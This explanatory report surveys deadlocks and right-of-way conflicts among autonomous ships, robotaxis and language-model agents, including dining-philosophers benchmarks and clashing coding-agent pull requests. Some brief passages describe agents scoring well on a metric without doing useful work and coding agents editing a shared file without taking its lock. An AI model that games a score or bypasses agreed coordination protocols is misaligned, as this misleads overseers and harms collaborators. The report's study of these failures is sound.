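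That record makes it easier to find a doubtful step. Rule 18 requires the ferry to avoid *impeding* the deep cargo ship, which is a different duty from keeping out of its way. Under Rule 8, a ship that others must not impede still has to obey the other rules once there is a risk of collision. Read literally, the rules still require the cargo ship to give way to the ferry, even though the program's record would contain a complete justification for not doing so.

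Translating angles into logic can introduce errors too. Verma and colleagues' program sorts directions into 32 sectors of 11.25 degrees. If each sector is centred on its nominal direction, as seems likely, the overtaking arc begins about 107 degrees from the bow instead of 112.5. A ship at 110 degrees to starboard would then count as overtaking. If that ship's program used exact angles, it would classify the encounter as a crossing, and both ships would stand on.

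Verma and colleagues worked through three scenarios on paper, assuming perfect sensors. They write that the framework reproduces expert decisions, but they report no comparison with decisions that experts actually made.

### Planning a manoeuvre

Patil and colleagues' planner rules out velocities that would lead to a collision if the other ship kept its course and speed, as well as those that would take the ship round the wrong side. It then picks the remaining velocity closest to the one the ship would have had in open water.

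That choice favours the smallest turn that works, whereas the COLREGs call for a turn the other officer can see. Woerner and colleagues criticise an earlier planner of this kind because, with badly chosen settings, it can easily make turns too small to notice. If Patil and colleagues' planner finds no permitted velocity, it stops the ship. Stopping can be dangerous, as it was for the *Wahkuna*, the yacht that stopped in the path of a container ship in fog.

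Other researchers use *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards and penalties. Random practice produces few difficult encounters, so Müller and colleagues searched for them. In each round of training, an optimisation program looked for movements of the other ship that would make the current version of the learner break the rule. The other ship also had to obey the rules, so that any violation was the learner's fault. The learner then practised on these encounters.

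Müller and colleagues compared this with ordinary training, in simulation only. They used three search methods, trained ten copies for each, and tested the copies on 10,000 random encounters and 10,000 encounters from the searches.

| | Ordinary training | Training on violations |
|---|---|---|
| Obeyed the rule when one applied, random encounters | 78% | 89–90% |
| Obeyed the rule when one applied, searched encounters | 36% | 72–73% |
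| Reached the destination, random encounters | 75% | 44–47% |

The new training clearly improved compliance, but the ships reached their destinations much less often. They made larger evasive turns, which Müller and colleagues describe as a trade-off between obeying the rules and reaching the goal. Even in random encounters, the ships broke the rule in about one in ten cases where it applied.

The scores also depend on what counts as a success. If random encounters in which no rule ever applied are included, ordinary training scores 95.7% and the new training at most 96.6%. A maker who advertised only those figures would hide most of the difference between the two methods.

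Müller and colleagues trained the ship only for encounters in which it had to give way or both ships had to turn. The results therefore do not show whether it would hold its course as a stand-on ship, or recognise when to stop doing so.

### Monitoring the other ship

A program that predicts a single path for the other ship may be wrong if waves or an unexpected turn change that ship's course. *Staying on Spec* describes a monitor that instead calculates a region the other ship will probably stay inside over the next 2.5 seconds. The monitor checks the encounter rules against the whole region and starts an evasive turn if any position in it might count as an encounter.

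The researchers tested the monitor on a one-metre model tug encountering a 2.6-metre model drillship in a laboratory pool, with and without waves. It detected all 40 encounters, and the vessels never collided. A monitor that followed only the central predicted path missed three of the six head-on encounters in still water, and when it was used with waves, the vessels collided in three of eight encounters. The samples are small, and the monitor that considers the whole region has an advantage because it reacts to less certain threats.

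In simulation, doubling the monitor's look-ahead setting made the tug start evasive action after 4.0 seconds instead of 6.8. A maker can therefore change what counts as "early" by changing one setting. Suppose a give-way ship's program is set to turn eight minutes before a collision, and a stand-on ship's program is set to stop waiting nine minutes before. The stand-on ship would act first in every encounter, and the give-way ship would have to plan around a ship it expected to hold its course.

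### Trials with two autonomous boats

In *Interaction-Aware Sampling-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Surface Vessels in Urban Waterways*, Trevisan, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues (2026) tested two self-steering boats on a lake at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands. Each boat was 90 centimetres long and moved at up to 0.3 metres a second. The boats met head-on ten times and crossed paths ten times, without a collision or a rule violation.

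Ten times a second, each boat's planner generates 1,000 possible sequences of thruster commands for both boats over the next ten seconds. A few are fixed manoeuvres, such as braking, so that giving way is always an option. The planner simulates each sequence and adds up penalties for things such as collisions, rule violations and slow progress. It then averages the sequences, giving far more weight to those with low totals, and carries out the first step of the result. In the lake trials, the penalty was 10,000 for a collision and 1,000 for breaking a rule, so the planner would normally break a rule to avoid a crash.

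Both boats ran this planner, so its assumption that the other boat was trying to minimise the same costs was true on the lake. The boats sent each other their positions and speeds by WiFi instead of detecting them with sensors, but they did not share their goals or plans. The trials are good evidence that two copies of the planner can coordinate without agreeing on a plan. They did not test encounters with a boat that had a different planner or a human at the helm, or encounters where the boats had to detect each other with sensors. In earlier work by some of the same researchers, the planner stopped its boat for a human-piloted boat that ignored the rules, but a large ship could not stop so easily.

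Twenty successes are also consistent with a fairly high failure rate. If two boats failed in one encounter out of ten, they would still have about a 12% chance of completing 20 encounters without a failure.

Trevisan and colleagues simulated 100 head-on meetings and 100 crossings in models of Amsterdam's canals. The results suggest that much depends on the shared assumption.

| Planner on both boats | Head-on: passed / deadlocked / collided | Crossing: passed / deadlocked / collided |
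|---|---|---|
| Plans for both boats | 100 / 0 / 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 |
| Assumes that the other boat holds its course | 92 / 2 / 6 | 98 / 0 / 2 |
| Older planner that treats the rules as a repulsive force | 52 / 37 / 11 | 74 / 23 / 3 |

When each boat assumed that the other would hold its course, both turned left in a quarter of the head-on runs, even though the planner penalized passing on the wrong side. In most of the crossing runs, the stand-on boat slowed and the give-way boat crossed ahead of it.

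Yet Trevisan and colleagues counted only 11 violations in those crossings, so their count seems to miss conduct that the COLREGs forbid or discourage. The planner penalises a boat for failing to give way to one on its starboard side and for passing an oncoming boat on the wrong side, but not for turning late, turning too little, or changing course as the stand-on boat. "No rule violation" on the lake probably has the same narrow meaning.

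### Scoring compliance

Woerner and colleagues propose a fuller way of scoring a ship from its recorded track. They score safety separately from obedience to the rules, because a ship can make the required turn and still pass too close. The safety score depends on how near the ships came and, optionally, on whether either was pointing at the other. The rule score starts at 100% and loses marks for particular faults.

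By default, a stand-on ship loses no points for changing course by up to 2 degrees. Beyond that, the deduction rises steadily to 50 points at 30 degrees, so a ship that turns 16 degrees loses 25. The evaluator should not deduct points if the ship turned for a good reason, such as avoiding a third ship, but a track doesn't show why the ship turned. Woerner and colleagues leave part of this problem to future work.

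For a give-way ship, whether a turn counts as "early" depends on the distance at which the ship detected the other. A ship that detects another at six miles and turns at three receives half the maximum deduction for delay. If a better radar had detected the other ship at 12 miles, the same turn would receive three-quarters of the maximum. This measure rewards prompt action, but two manoeuvres that look identical to the officer on the other ship can get different scores.

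Woerner and colleagues count a 30-degree turn as readily apparent and reduce the score for smaller turns only when the calculated penalty reaches 30%. Taken literally, their procedure deducts nothing for a 13-degree turn at constant speed but cuts the score to 35% for a 12-degree turn, before any other deductions. They expect evaluators to adjust these settings, so one authority could pass a ship that another would fail.

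A high score doesn't guarantee that human officers will understand what a ship is doing. Woerner and colleagues mention the "Law of Gross Tonnage", a custom the *Apache*'s officers may have relied on when they expected a trawler to turn away from their tanker. A small autonomous vessel that correctly stood on could surprise officers who rely on it. A planner that revises its course ten times a second may also produce a long, gentle curve. This is safe if the other ship has predicted it, but an officer would find it hard to distinguish from no turn.

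### Should the rules change for machines?

Woerner and colleagues think autonomous ships should follow the existing rules. They point out that the COLREGs define a vessel without reference to who or what is steering it. They ask only for clarifications, such as what counts as sight and whether autonomous ships need special lights or sound signals.

The best reason for this approach is that autonomous ships will share the sea with crewed ships for a long time. If autonomous ships had their own priority rules, an officer would have to know whether another ship was autonomous to work out which ship should give way. Officers already misclassify encounters under the present rules, and they could also make mistakes about which ships are autonomous.

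One argument for amending the rules is that two programs can each follow a defensible reading of the present wording and both stand on. Another is that the rules can impose incompatible duties when three or more ships meet. Posetal games address this problem by ranking the duties. Müller and colleagues avoided such encounters in training because the ship might have been unable to obey every rule. They argue that researchers need to develop formal rules that several ships can all satisfy before anyone can give assurances about how autonomous ships will behave.

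An amendment could also require autonomous ships to broadcast their intended routes, since machines can exchange exact plans quickly, which officers mostly can't do. Trevisan and colleagues' simulations of four boats give this some support. In the narrow Herengracht canal, boats that shared their next goals took 40.5 seconds on average to finish, compared with 56.1 seconds when they had to guess each other's goals. They broke no rules in 20 runs, compared with two violations without sharing. In the wider Prinsengracht, sharing made almost no difference. All the boats ran the same planner, so the results don't show how well sharing would work between ships from different makers.

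Knowing another ship's route can also encourage an officer to wait, as the *Verity*'s officer waited for the *Polesie* to make a planned turn that came four minutes late. Many small craft would lack the equipment to send or receive routes. And if two ships broadcast routes that meet at the same place and time, they still need a rule for which one changes its route.

Route exchange therefore seems more useful as an addition to the priority rules than as a replacement. A ship could use the route another ship shares to plan a better manoeuvre, but its duty to give way would not depend on receiving that message.

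The more urgent change may be to agree on numerical thresholds for the programs without changing the text officers use. Woerner and colleagues would let evaluators adjust thresholds to local custom. That seems reasonable for how early or how far a ship should turn, but it is much riskier for the thresholds that assign roles, because ships certified in different regions will meet. The role thresholds need to be the same everywhere, and IMO's code for autonomous ships would be one place to set them.

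## Standoffs between self-driving cars

Signs, signals and painted lines determine which car has the right of way in most encounters before the cars meet. Self-driving cars tend to get stuck where these are missing or stop working.

### Gaps in the road rules

When two cars meet on a two-way street lined with parked cars, there may be room for only one to pass. Both have a right to be there, and usually no rule determines which must back up, so the drivers have to work it out themselves. California does have a rule for hills, where the driver going down must yield and, if necessary, reverse.

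The right-of-way rule at four-way stops fails when four cars arrive together. Many car parks have no priority signs. Every car that enters a dead-end street has to leave the same way, past any cars coming in.

Human drivers usually settle these standoffs within seconds by reversing, pulling in or waving the other driver through, according to DM News' *Two Waymo Robotaxis Get Stuck Head-to-Head on San Francisco Side Street*. The car news site InsideEVs credits "informal negotiation, improvisation, and nonverbal communication". Drivers also signal by creeping forward. A driver who edges a metre into a junction shows that they intend to go, but can still stop if the other driver does the same.

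A robotaxi, or driverless taxi, has no driver to wave another car through, but it can signal that it intends to go by creeping forward. If the other car runs the same program, both may creep forward and then stop at the same moments.

### Sorting the incidents by cause

Most of the reported standoffs involve Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Nearly all the evidence comes from bystanders' videos, which show where each car stopped but not why its software kept it there.

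In the clearest case, reported by DM News, two Waymos met head-on in a San Francisco side street with room for one car and repeatedly tried to edge past each other. The person who filmed them called it "10 minutes of amusement". It looks like mutual yield that turned into livelock, in which each car starts, detects that the other has started, and stops again. DM News writes that neither car would decisively give way, which could also describe mutual insistence. The repeated hesitation makes mutual yield more likely, but the video isn't enough to confirm it.

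Miami New Times describes a 21-second clip of two Waymos stopped at an intersection in Miami Beach while traffic builds up. The clip is too short to tell whether they were waiting for each other.

A video from November 2024 shows how a jam can form. According to California Insider's *Waymo Vehicle ‘Standoff’ in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness*, two Waymos were stuck behind an Amazon van, and a third had stopped while apparently trying to pass the van from the other direction. Cars on both sides needed the strip of road beside the van. A fourth Waymo had pulled up behind the third, taking the space the third might have reversed into.

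In the best-known standoff, on 6 December 2025, three Waymos blocked a dead-end residential street in San Francisco. A video of it has more than 3 million views, according to KTVU's *Waymo standoff in San Francisco goes viral, company responds*. KGO's *3 Waymo self-driving cars in 'standoff' cause traffic jam in San Francisco* (2025) reports that two of the cars appeared to have hit each other, and that the third, coming the other way, seems to have stopped when it sensed them. The apparent collision makes this weaker evidence of a right-of-way failure. Jalopnik's *Waymo Three Way Is Not As Thrilling At It Sounds* reports that the street cleared only after a Waymo employee arrived.

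No priority rule would have let the third car through. The video begins after the other two cars touched, so it doesn't show what caused the contact, but they may have failed to coordinate. Banafa, an AI expert quoted by California Insider, says that in tight spots "too much caution can lead to indecision or minor bumps".

In other cases, the cars had nothing to settle between them:

- Two Waymos stayed put at a green light, and a driver waited behind them for 50 minutes before calling the police, according to Motor1's *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’*. The signal had already given them priority.
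- Twenty-three Waymos queued behind a van in San Francisco because a double solid line kept them from passing it, according to Herger (2026), in *Double Parked Box Truck Confuses 20+ Waymos*.
- On 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu froze at once in Wuhan and trapped passengers for up to two hours, as Fortune (2026) reports.

A better right-of-way convention would not have helped in any of these cases. But the queue behind the van has the same cause as many standoffs, which is that cars running the same software tend to get stuck for the same reason.

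### The power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that many of Waymo's roughly 1,000 cars in the city stopped at intersections with their hazard lights blinking. The mayor heard that some were blocking emergency vehicles. Waymo suspended its service that evening, and tow-truck operators spent hours removing cars.

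Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers should, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But a car that is unsure may also ask a remote worker to confirm its choice. The worker advises the car but doesn't drive it. The power cut produced so many requests that a backlog built up, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

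At least at first, many of the cars were waiting for people rather than each other. They had a workable priority rule but did not act on it without human permission.

A small shortage of staff can cause long delays. Suppose the cars send 12 requests a minute and the staff can answer 10. After half an hour, 60 requests are waiting, and a new one waits six minutes for an answer. By then some of the waiting cars are blocking others, which may send requests of their own.

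Before Waymo published its account, Bryant Walker Smith considered three explanations in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, a legal analysis. The cars might have lost their wireless connections. Waymo's staff might have been able to reach the cars but not to suggest anything their software would accept. Or there might have been more requests than the staff could handle, and Waymo might have had a poor system for sorting and assigning them. Waymo's account fits the last explanation best, although it doesn't describe how the company sorted the requests.

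Smith was also struck by pictures of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Suppose car C is stuck behind B, and B is stuck behind A. All three send requests for help, and C's arrives first. If the staff answer in order, C gets permission to go but can't move until A and B do. The staff should answer A first, but to know that, they need a record of which car is waiting for which, such as a wait-for graph. Smith thinks this may be difficult for a company whose system treats each car as independent.

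### Cars from different companies

Witnesses have also recorded at least two standoffs between different companies' cars, both in Austin, Texas, in late 2026.

In October, a Waymo and a robotaxi from Amazon's Zoox met head-on in a narrow street with parked cars on both sides, and a Tesla Cybercab was also involved. The Waymo kept edging forward and the Cybercab tried to reverse out of the way, but after several moves back and forth the cars were still stuck. This account comes from 快科技's *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), a Chinese technology news item based on a bystander's video and description.

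If that is right, those two cars had chosen compatible roles, with one going and the other yielding. The arrangement may have failed because a third car was in the way or the Cybercab had too little room behind it, but this is hard to tell without the cars' own records.

快科技 blames the standoffs on the companies' separate programs, which have no way to negotiate priority. *First Robotaxi Triell* (Herger, 2026) adds that developers trained these cars to cope with erratic human drivers, and that other robotaxis are erratic in a different way. Both explanations are plausible, but Waymos also get stuck with other Waymos, so a common program would not be enough to prevent standoffs.

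In the November case, a Cybercab passenger said that a Waymo turned right into the wrong lane and stopped nose to nose with the Cybercab while a second Waymo came up behind (Alvarez, 2026, *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin*). The first Waymo did not have the right of way, but the Cybercab could not back up to let it through because the second Waymo was blocking it.

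### Searching for deadlocks in simulation

Videos don't show how often cars get stuck, since people rarely film the meetings that go smoothly. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *STCLocker*, built a tool that searches a driving simulator for situations in which several cars running the same program deadlock. It works as follows:

1. The tool places up to about six cars on a map and gives each a starting point, a destination and a departure time.
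2. It runs the simulation and scores the result. A situation scores as more promising if the cars' paths cross often, and if two cars reach the same crossing point slowly and at nearly the same time.
3. It then changes the situation. If one car reached a crossing point after 20 seconds and another after 26, the tool can start the first car 3 seconds later and the second 3 seconds earlier. It can also add a car whose route crosses more of the others.
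4. It keeps the new situation if the score has improved, and repeats the process for two hours.

The tool counts one car as waiting for another if it has stood still for five seconds and the two cars' predicted paths conflicted just before it stopped. If the cars are waiting for each other in a cycle, the tool flags a deadlock. The researchers then watched the recordings to confirm the deadlock.

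The tests covered two research systems, not any company's robotaxi software. Roach learned to drive by reinforcement learning. OpenCDA has separate modules for tasks such as planning, and its cars can communicate to cooperate. Both systems received perfect information about the vehicles around them. The maps were a four-way intersection, a T-junction, a roundabout and a motorway merge. Each figure below is the total from four two-hour searches, one per map, averaged over five repeats.

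| System | Search | Deadlocks flagged | Deadlocks confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roach | Random situations | 7.6 | 5.4 |
| Roach | STCLocker | 65.4 | 46.4 |
| OpenCDA | Random situations | 38.0 | 21.8 |
| OpenCDA | STCLocker | 122.8 | 48.2 |

These are counts of deadlocks found in a fixed time, so they don't show what share of encounters between cars end in deadlock. A search designed to find deadlocks would overstate that share anyway.

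Cheng and colleagues conclude that Roach cooperates better than OpenCDA, because the tool flagged about half as many deadlocks for Roach. That is doubtful, since they confirmed almost equal numbers for the two. The random situations support their conclusion more strongly, because OpenCDA had four times as many confirmed deadlocks as Roach.

Communication did not prevent deadlock in either comparison. Cheng and colleagues suggest that OpenCDA's cooperation rules are too sensitive to the order in which the cars decide. In one motorway merge, a car slowed to join a convoy behind a second car, and the second car slowed to avoid the first.

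### Making the cars more assertive

After the power cut, Waymo began sending its cars information about outages so that they could cross dark intersections "more decisively". According to Axios' *Robotaxi operators learn from stumbles* (2026), Waymo attorney Allison Drutchas later told a US regulator's forum that when remote staff are overwhelmed, a car should "trust its opinion and proceed" without an answer. The car would still treat the intersection as a four-way stop and yield to other traffic. This change seems sensible because the four-way-stop rule still gives each car its turn.

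Assertiveness is riskier in a narrow street, where no rule determines who goes first. In the earlier game between identical agents, each went with probability 1/11. If a company raised that to 30%, both cars would yield 49% of the time instead of 83%, but both would go 9% of the time, about 11 times as often as before. The company might accept that at walking pace, where the cars may only end up nose to nose, but at a fast junction they could crash.

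Each company also has a reason to make its own cars pushier, because a car that keeps pushing forward does well against cars that yield. If every company does this, two cars that meet will both insist on going first instead of both yielding.

### Coordinating a fleet

A company that knows where all its cars are can tell one to reverse, or avoid sending two into the same narrow street from opposite ends. It could also have diverted most of the 23 Waymos before they joined the queue behind the van. In simple standoffs between two of its cars, the company may not need a dispatcher. Each car could broadcast its fleet number, and the car with the lower number could back up if it had room.

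Fleet control depends on a working network, which may fail in the same emergency that makes fleet control necessary. A fault in the central system could also stop every car at once. A company can't move its competitors' cars, but fleet control might still have helped in the November standoff in Austin, because Waymo owned two of the three cars and either could have made room for the Cybercab.

Remote staff can deal with situations that no programmer foresaw, but a company needs enough of them for the hour when the most cars need help. They can advise only their own company's cars. If advisers at two companies each tell their car to let the other go first, the cars will still be stuck, so the advisers would need a direct line to each other.

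### Detecting a deadlock and forcing a role

A car could instead recognise that it is in deadlock and break it, usually by reversing. But deadlock is hard to recognise. Even though STCLocker was given perfect information about the cars' positions, people confirmed only about 70% of the deadlocks it flagged for Roach and 40% of those for OpenCDA. A simple timer did worse, at 46% and 20%. A car that acted on every alarm would often reverse unnecessarily and risk hitting something behind it.

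The two cars also need a tie-breaker, as Chandra, Singh and colleagues point out in *Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (2025), a survey of robots in tight spaces. Random delays could provide one without any messages, even between cars from different companies. Suppose each car waits a random time between 5 and 15 seconds and then reverses, unless it has already detected the other car moving, and that detection takes 2 seconds. Both cars will reverse 36% of the time. If they choose delays between 5 and 35 seconds, this falls to 13%, but the first car moves after 15 seconds on average instead of about 8. The method also works if only one company uses it, provided the other company's car drives on once the road is clear.

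*Neuromorphic Decision Dynamics for Deadlock-free Safe Navigation in Congested Environments* (Sinhmar, Srivastava and Leonard, 2026) describes a controller meant to keep deadlocks from forming. Each robot stays on its planned path and changes only its speed. It estimates when it and each nearby robot will enter and leave the area where their paths cross. If those times overlap, the robot due to arrive first speeds up, the other slows down, or both. As in the opinion-guided method, small differences grow until the robots settle on an order.

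Sinhmar and colleagues prove that groups of any size will do this without messages or preset priorities, within limits on sensing, reaction time and speed control. Different companies could use the controller, since it needs only the positions and speeds that each car can observe. But the proof assumes that every car in the group runs the controller, so the companies would still have to agree on a common method.

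The controller suits junctions and merges better than narrow streets. Two cars that meet head-on in a street one car wide can't get past each other by changing speed. Sinhmar and colleagues leave head-on meetings to a separate program that plans a new path.

For those meetings, California's hill rule may be a better model, because cars from any manufacturer can measure the slope. On level ground, a rule could use compass headings instead, for example by giving priority to any car heading at least partly east. Two cars facing each other on a straight street would then get different roles, though streets that run exactly north–south would need a separate fixed choice. The car without priority would still need room to reverse, so the rule would need an exception for when another car is close behind it.

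## Language-model agents that share resources

Language-model agents compete for files, databases and accounts. Two coding agents may try to edit the same file or change the same branch (a separate line of work on a shared program). Others may call an online service that limits requests per minute, or try to book the last seat on a flight. As on a narrow street, one agent has to go first, but the platform that holds the file or the seat can often make the other wait.

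Coding agents already often work in the same project. They usually submit work as a pull request, a proposed change that the project's maintainers can accept or reject. According to *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026), the software-hosting site GitHub reported that agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month in June 2026. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (Xu, Subramanian and Karthik, 2026) examined 2,807 projects that had received pull requests from agents and found that 40% of them had at least two open at the same time.

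### Locks, leases, queues and versioned writes

Suppose agents A and B open the same file. A speeds up one function and saves. B, still working from the old copy, fixes another function and saves, which overwrites A's change without either agent noticing. *Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which treats such clashes as a database problem, calls this a lost update. It also describes stale reads. For example, if B renames a function after A has read the file, A may write new code that still uses the old name.

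Programmers have four standard tools for preventing this.

| Tool | Which agent goes first | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Lock | The one that takes the lock, while the others wait for it to finish | An agent that crashes or forgets to release the lock blocks everyone |
| Lease | The same, but the lock expires after a set time | A slow agent may still be working when its lease runs out |
| Queue | The one whose request arrives first | A short job can wait behind a long one |
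| Versioned write | The one that saves first, because the platform rejects a save based on an old copy | The loser has to redo its work |

All four are right-of-way conventions that break ties by order of arrival. They work well for programs that finish in milliseconds, but a language-model agent may take minutes between reading a file and changing it.

In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin describes how the software company Cursor tried to have 20 agents of equal status divide work through a file protected by a lock. The agents held the lock too long, failed to release it, or edited the file without taking it. Together they did about as much work as two or three agents would have. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin adds that more prompting didn't help. Versioned writes were more reliable, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes.

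Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoAgent*, tested these tools on ten workloads in which agents were likely to clash. Without coordination, only 13% of trials succeeded. With locks, the agents deadlocked 0.81 times per trial and were barely faster than agents working one at a time. With a form of versioned writing that made an agent start again after a conflict, they were slower than agents working one at a time and used 1.83 times as many tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes.

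These tools also need every agent to go through the same program. A company can arrange that for its own agents, and an airline's booking system can do it for everyone who wants a seat. But suppose agent A has reserved the last seat and needs the last hotel room, while agent B has reserved the room and needs the seat. The airline and the hotel have each served their customers in order, and neither can detect the deadlock. If the reservations are leases, they eventually expire, but the agents may then try again and get stuck in the same way.

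Leases can work without a central server if agents record them in a shared project, as in the system that Sarkar built and tested in *Before the Pull Request* (2026). But an agent can ignore such a lease. Even when agents obey, a lease settles only who works on a task now, so an agent that waits its turn may not know that the task is already finished. In a simulation with 32 simple scripted agents, 78% of completed work repeated something already finished. Leases reduced this to 64%, and adding a shared record of finished tasks reduced it to zero. Real agents would give different figures, but they should have the same problem if they use leases alone.

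### The dining philosophers

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra devised the standard puzzle about shared resources in the 1960s. Philosophers sit round a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each philosopher needs both adjacent forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left at once, each waits for the one on the right and nobody ever eats.

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested five language models and a baseline that made random legal moves on this puzzle. Every philosopher in a run was a copy of the same model. At each step, a philosopher could grab the left fork, grab the right fork, release what it held, or wait. A philosopher with both forks at the end of a step ate and put them down. If two tried to grab the same fork, the lower-numbered philosopher got it. A run lasted at most 30 steps.

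These are the deadlock rates with five philosophers, the default instructions and no messages.

| Player | Runs of each kind | All move at once | Take turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 30 | 13.3% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 20 | 25% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20 | 55% | 60% |
| Grok 4.1 | 20 | 70% | 25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30 | 76.7% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 90% | 0% |

When all the agents moved at once, every model deadlocked more often than random players did, although chance could explain GPT-5.2's result. This roughly fits the symmetry argument, since copies that reason alike tend to reach for the same side. The number of meals eaten also matters, and GPT-5.2, Claude and Grok ate nearly 50% more than the random players.

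Hasan and BusiReddyGari then changed the conditions for Gemini, which had deadlocked most often.

| Change | Deadlock | Meals per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0.15 |
| One round of messages before each move | 86.7% | 0.14 |
| Three rounds of messages | 0% | 0.56 |
| Five rounds of messages | 5% | 0.53 |
| A rule about which fork to take first | 0% | 0.73 |
| An instruction to wait at random | 0% | 0.28 |
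| An instruction to reason about the neighbours | 5% | 0.59 |
| Ten philosophers instead of five | 10% | 1.11 |

Letting the agents remember the last three or five steps made no clear difference. One round of messages probably fails because all the copies write before reading any of the others' messages, so they can announce the same plan. With more rounds, they can respond to any differences between their messages. Even in the three-round runs, though, the agents did what they had announced only 76% of the time.

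### Why the fork rule works

The most productive five-philosopher condition used a parity rule. Philosophers are numbered 0 to 4, and each sits to the right of the one before. Even-numbered philosophers take the right fork first, and odd-numbered ones take the left fork first. Nobody reaches for a second fork before getting the first.

Philosopher 0's right fork is also philosopher 1's left fork, and both try to pick it up before their other fork. Whichever one fails must wait empty-handed. A circular deadlock requires all five philosophers to hold a fork, so it can't happen.

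If every agent follows the rule without hesitating, the first three steps go like this.

| Philosopher | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Takes right fork | Waits for left fork, which 4 holds | Takes left fork and eats |
| 1 | Loses left fork to 0 | Waits | Waits |
| 2 | Takes right fork | Takes left fork and eats | Takes right fork |
| 3 | Loses left fork to 2 | Waits | Loses left fork to 2 |
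| 4 | Takes right fork | Takes left fork and eats | Loses right fork to 0 |

The table also shows the usual drawback of a fixed priority order. Because the simulator always gives a disputed fork to the lower-numbered philosopher, philosophers 1 and 3 lose every contest and never eat. Gemini's agents ate less often than the philosophers in this idealised simulation, and their meals were also shared very unevenly. Their fairness score of 0.41, where 1 means equal shares, was the lowest of any condition in the study.

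### Did Claude's agents yield to each other?

When the philosophers took turns, Claude's agents deadlocked in 12 of 20 runs. They waited on about 36% of their moves in those runs, compared with 11% for Gemini's agents. This looks like mutual yielding, with each agent leaving the forks for its neighbours.

On the whole, the stalled runs look more like ordinary deadlock than mutual yield. In those runs, no philosopher ever held two forks, but none put one down either, and most of the other moves were failed attempts to grab a fork. An agent that keeps a fork while it waits for a second one isn't giving way. Some of the waits may still have been attempts to let a neighbour go first.

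The 60% figure is doubtful. Hasan and BusiReddyGari write that they also counted a run as deadlocked if time ran out before every philosopher had eaten a target number of meals. But they report a 0% deadlock rate for random players taking turns, even though the five players together averaged only 1.4 meals per run, which means some ate nothing.

The fairness scores suggest that the counting affected the comparison between models. A run in which nobody eats scores 1 for fairness. Otherwise, the maximum score is 0.2 for one meal, 0.4 for two, and so on. Gemini's agents averaged 1.7 meals and a fairness score of 0.75 when they took turns. Those averages are possible only if nobody ate in at least 40% of their runs, yet none of those runs counted as a deadlock. Claude's agents averaged 2.3 meals, slightly more than Gemini's, so it is hard to conclude that they coordinated worse.

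### Protocol or capability?

Hasan and BusiReddyGari conclude that the protocol, not the model's capability, determines whether a model coordinates or deadlocks. Their best evidence is that adding one paragraph cut Gemini's deadlock rate from 90% to zero. With 20 runs per condition, the true rate after the change could still be as high as about 16%, but the drop is far too large to be due to chance.

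The first half of that conclusion is better supported than the second. Under identical conditions, Gemini deadlocked in 27 of 30 runs and GPT-5.2 in 5 of 20, so the choice of model also mattered. The messages and the added instructions were tested in depth only on Gemini, and a weaker model might not follow the parity rule.

Gemini also succeeded without a stated rule. After three rounds of messages, its agents had worked out compatible roles, which takes some capability. The results with the instruction to reason about the neighbours are weaker evidence of capability, because that instruction also suggested waiting if everyone seemed likely to grab a resource. If all the copies followed this advice, they would all wait, so randomness in their output presumably made them act differently.

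The effect of a bigger table is harder to explain. Hasan and BusiReddyGari point out that random grabs are less likely to leave everyone holding one fork when there are ten philosophers, but Gemini's agents weren't choosing at random. Suppose each agent independently reached for its usual side with the same probability at both tables, and the first move decided the run. If five agents all chose that side 90% of the time, ten would do so 81% of the time. The actual deadlock rate with ten was 10%, so the agents must have behaved differently at the larger table.

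Slightly newer models still deadlock. In *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (2026), Hasan and BusiReddyGari had five philosophers take turns in a random order, with five turns each. Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.2 deadlocked in 10% of runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 30% and GPT-5.4 in 53%, although the instructions warned of the danger. These rates aren't directly comparable with DPBench's because the runs were shorter and eating took a separate move.

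A smaller model, Mistral-Small 24B, deadlocked in only 17% of runs, but its agents never ate. They chose to wait only 6% of the time, so they kept acting without making progress, which may have been livelock. They still scored 0.83, close to Claude Opus 4.7's 0.87, because the scoring formula awarded a full point for avoiding deadlock. Training agents on such a score could produce agents that avoid deadlock but do no useful work.

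### Clashing edits and duplicated work

Coding agents' changes also conflict in practice. Xu and colleagues took one pair of simultaneously open pull requests from each of 747 projects and tried to merge them. In the 716 cases they could test, the changes conflicted in 20% of pairs by the same kind of agent and 42% of pairs by different kinds. The 42% figure comes from the few projects that use several kinds of agent, and those projects may differ from the rest in other ways. For many of the conflicting files, one agent had deleted the file and the other had changed it, or both had created different versions of the same new file.

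*AgenticFlict* (2026) reports a larger test, in which 28% of 107,000 agent pull requests conflicted with the code they were meant to join. The test had no human comparison, so it doesn't show that agents cause conflicts more often than people do. Agents also duplicate work. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) reports that 142 of 600 rejected agent pull requests repeated a change someone had already submitted.

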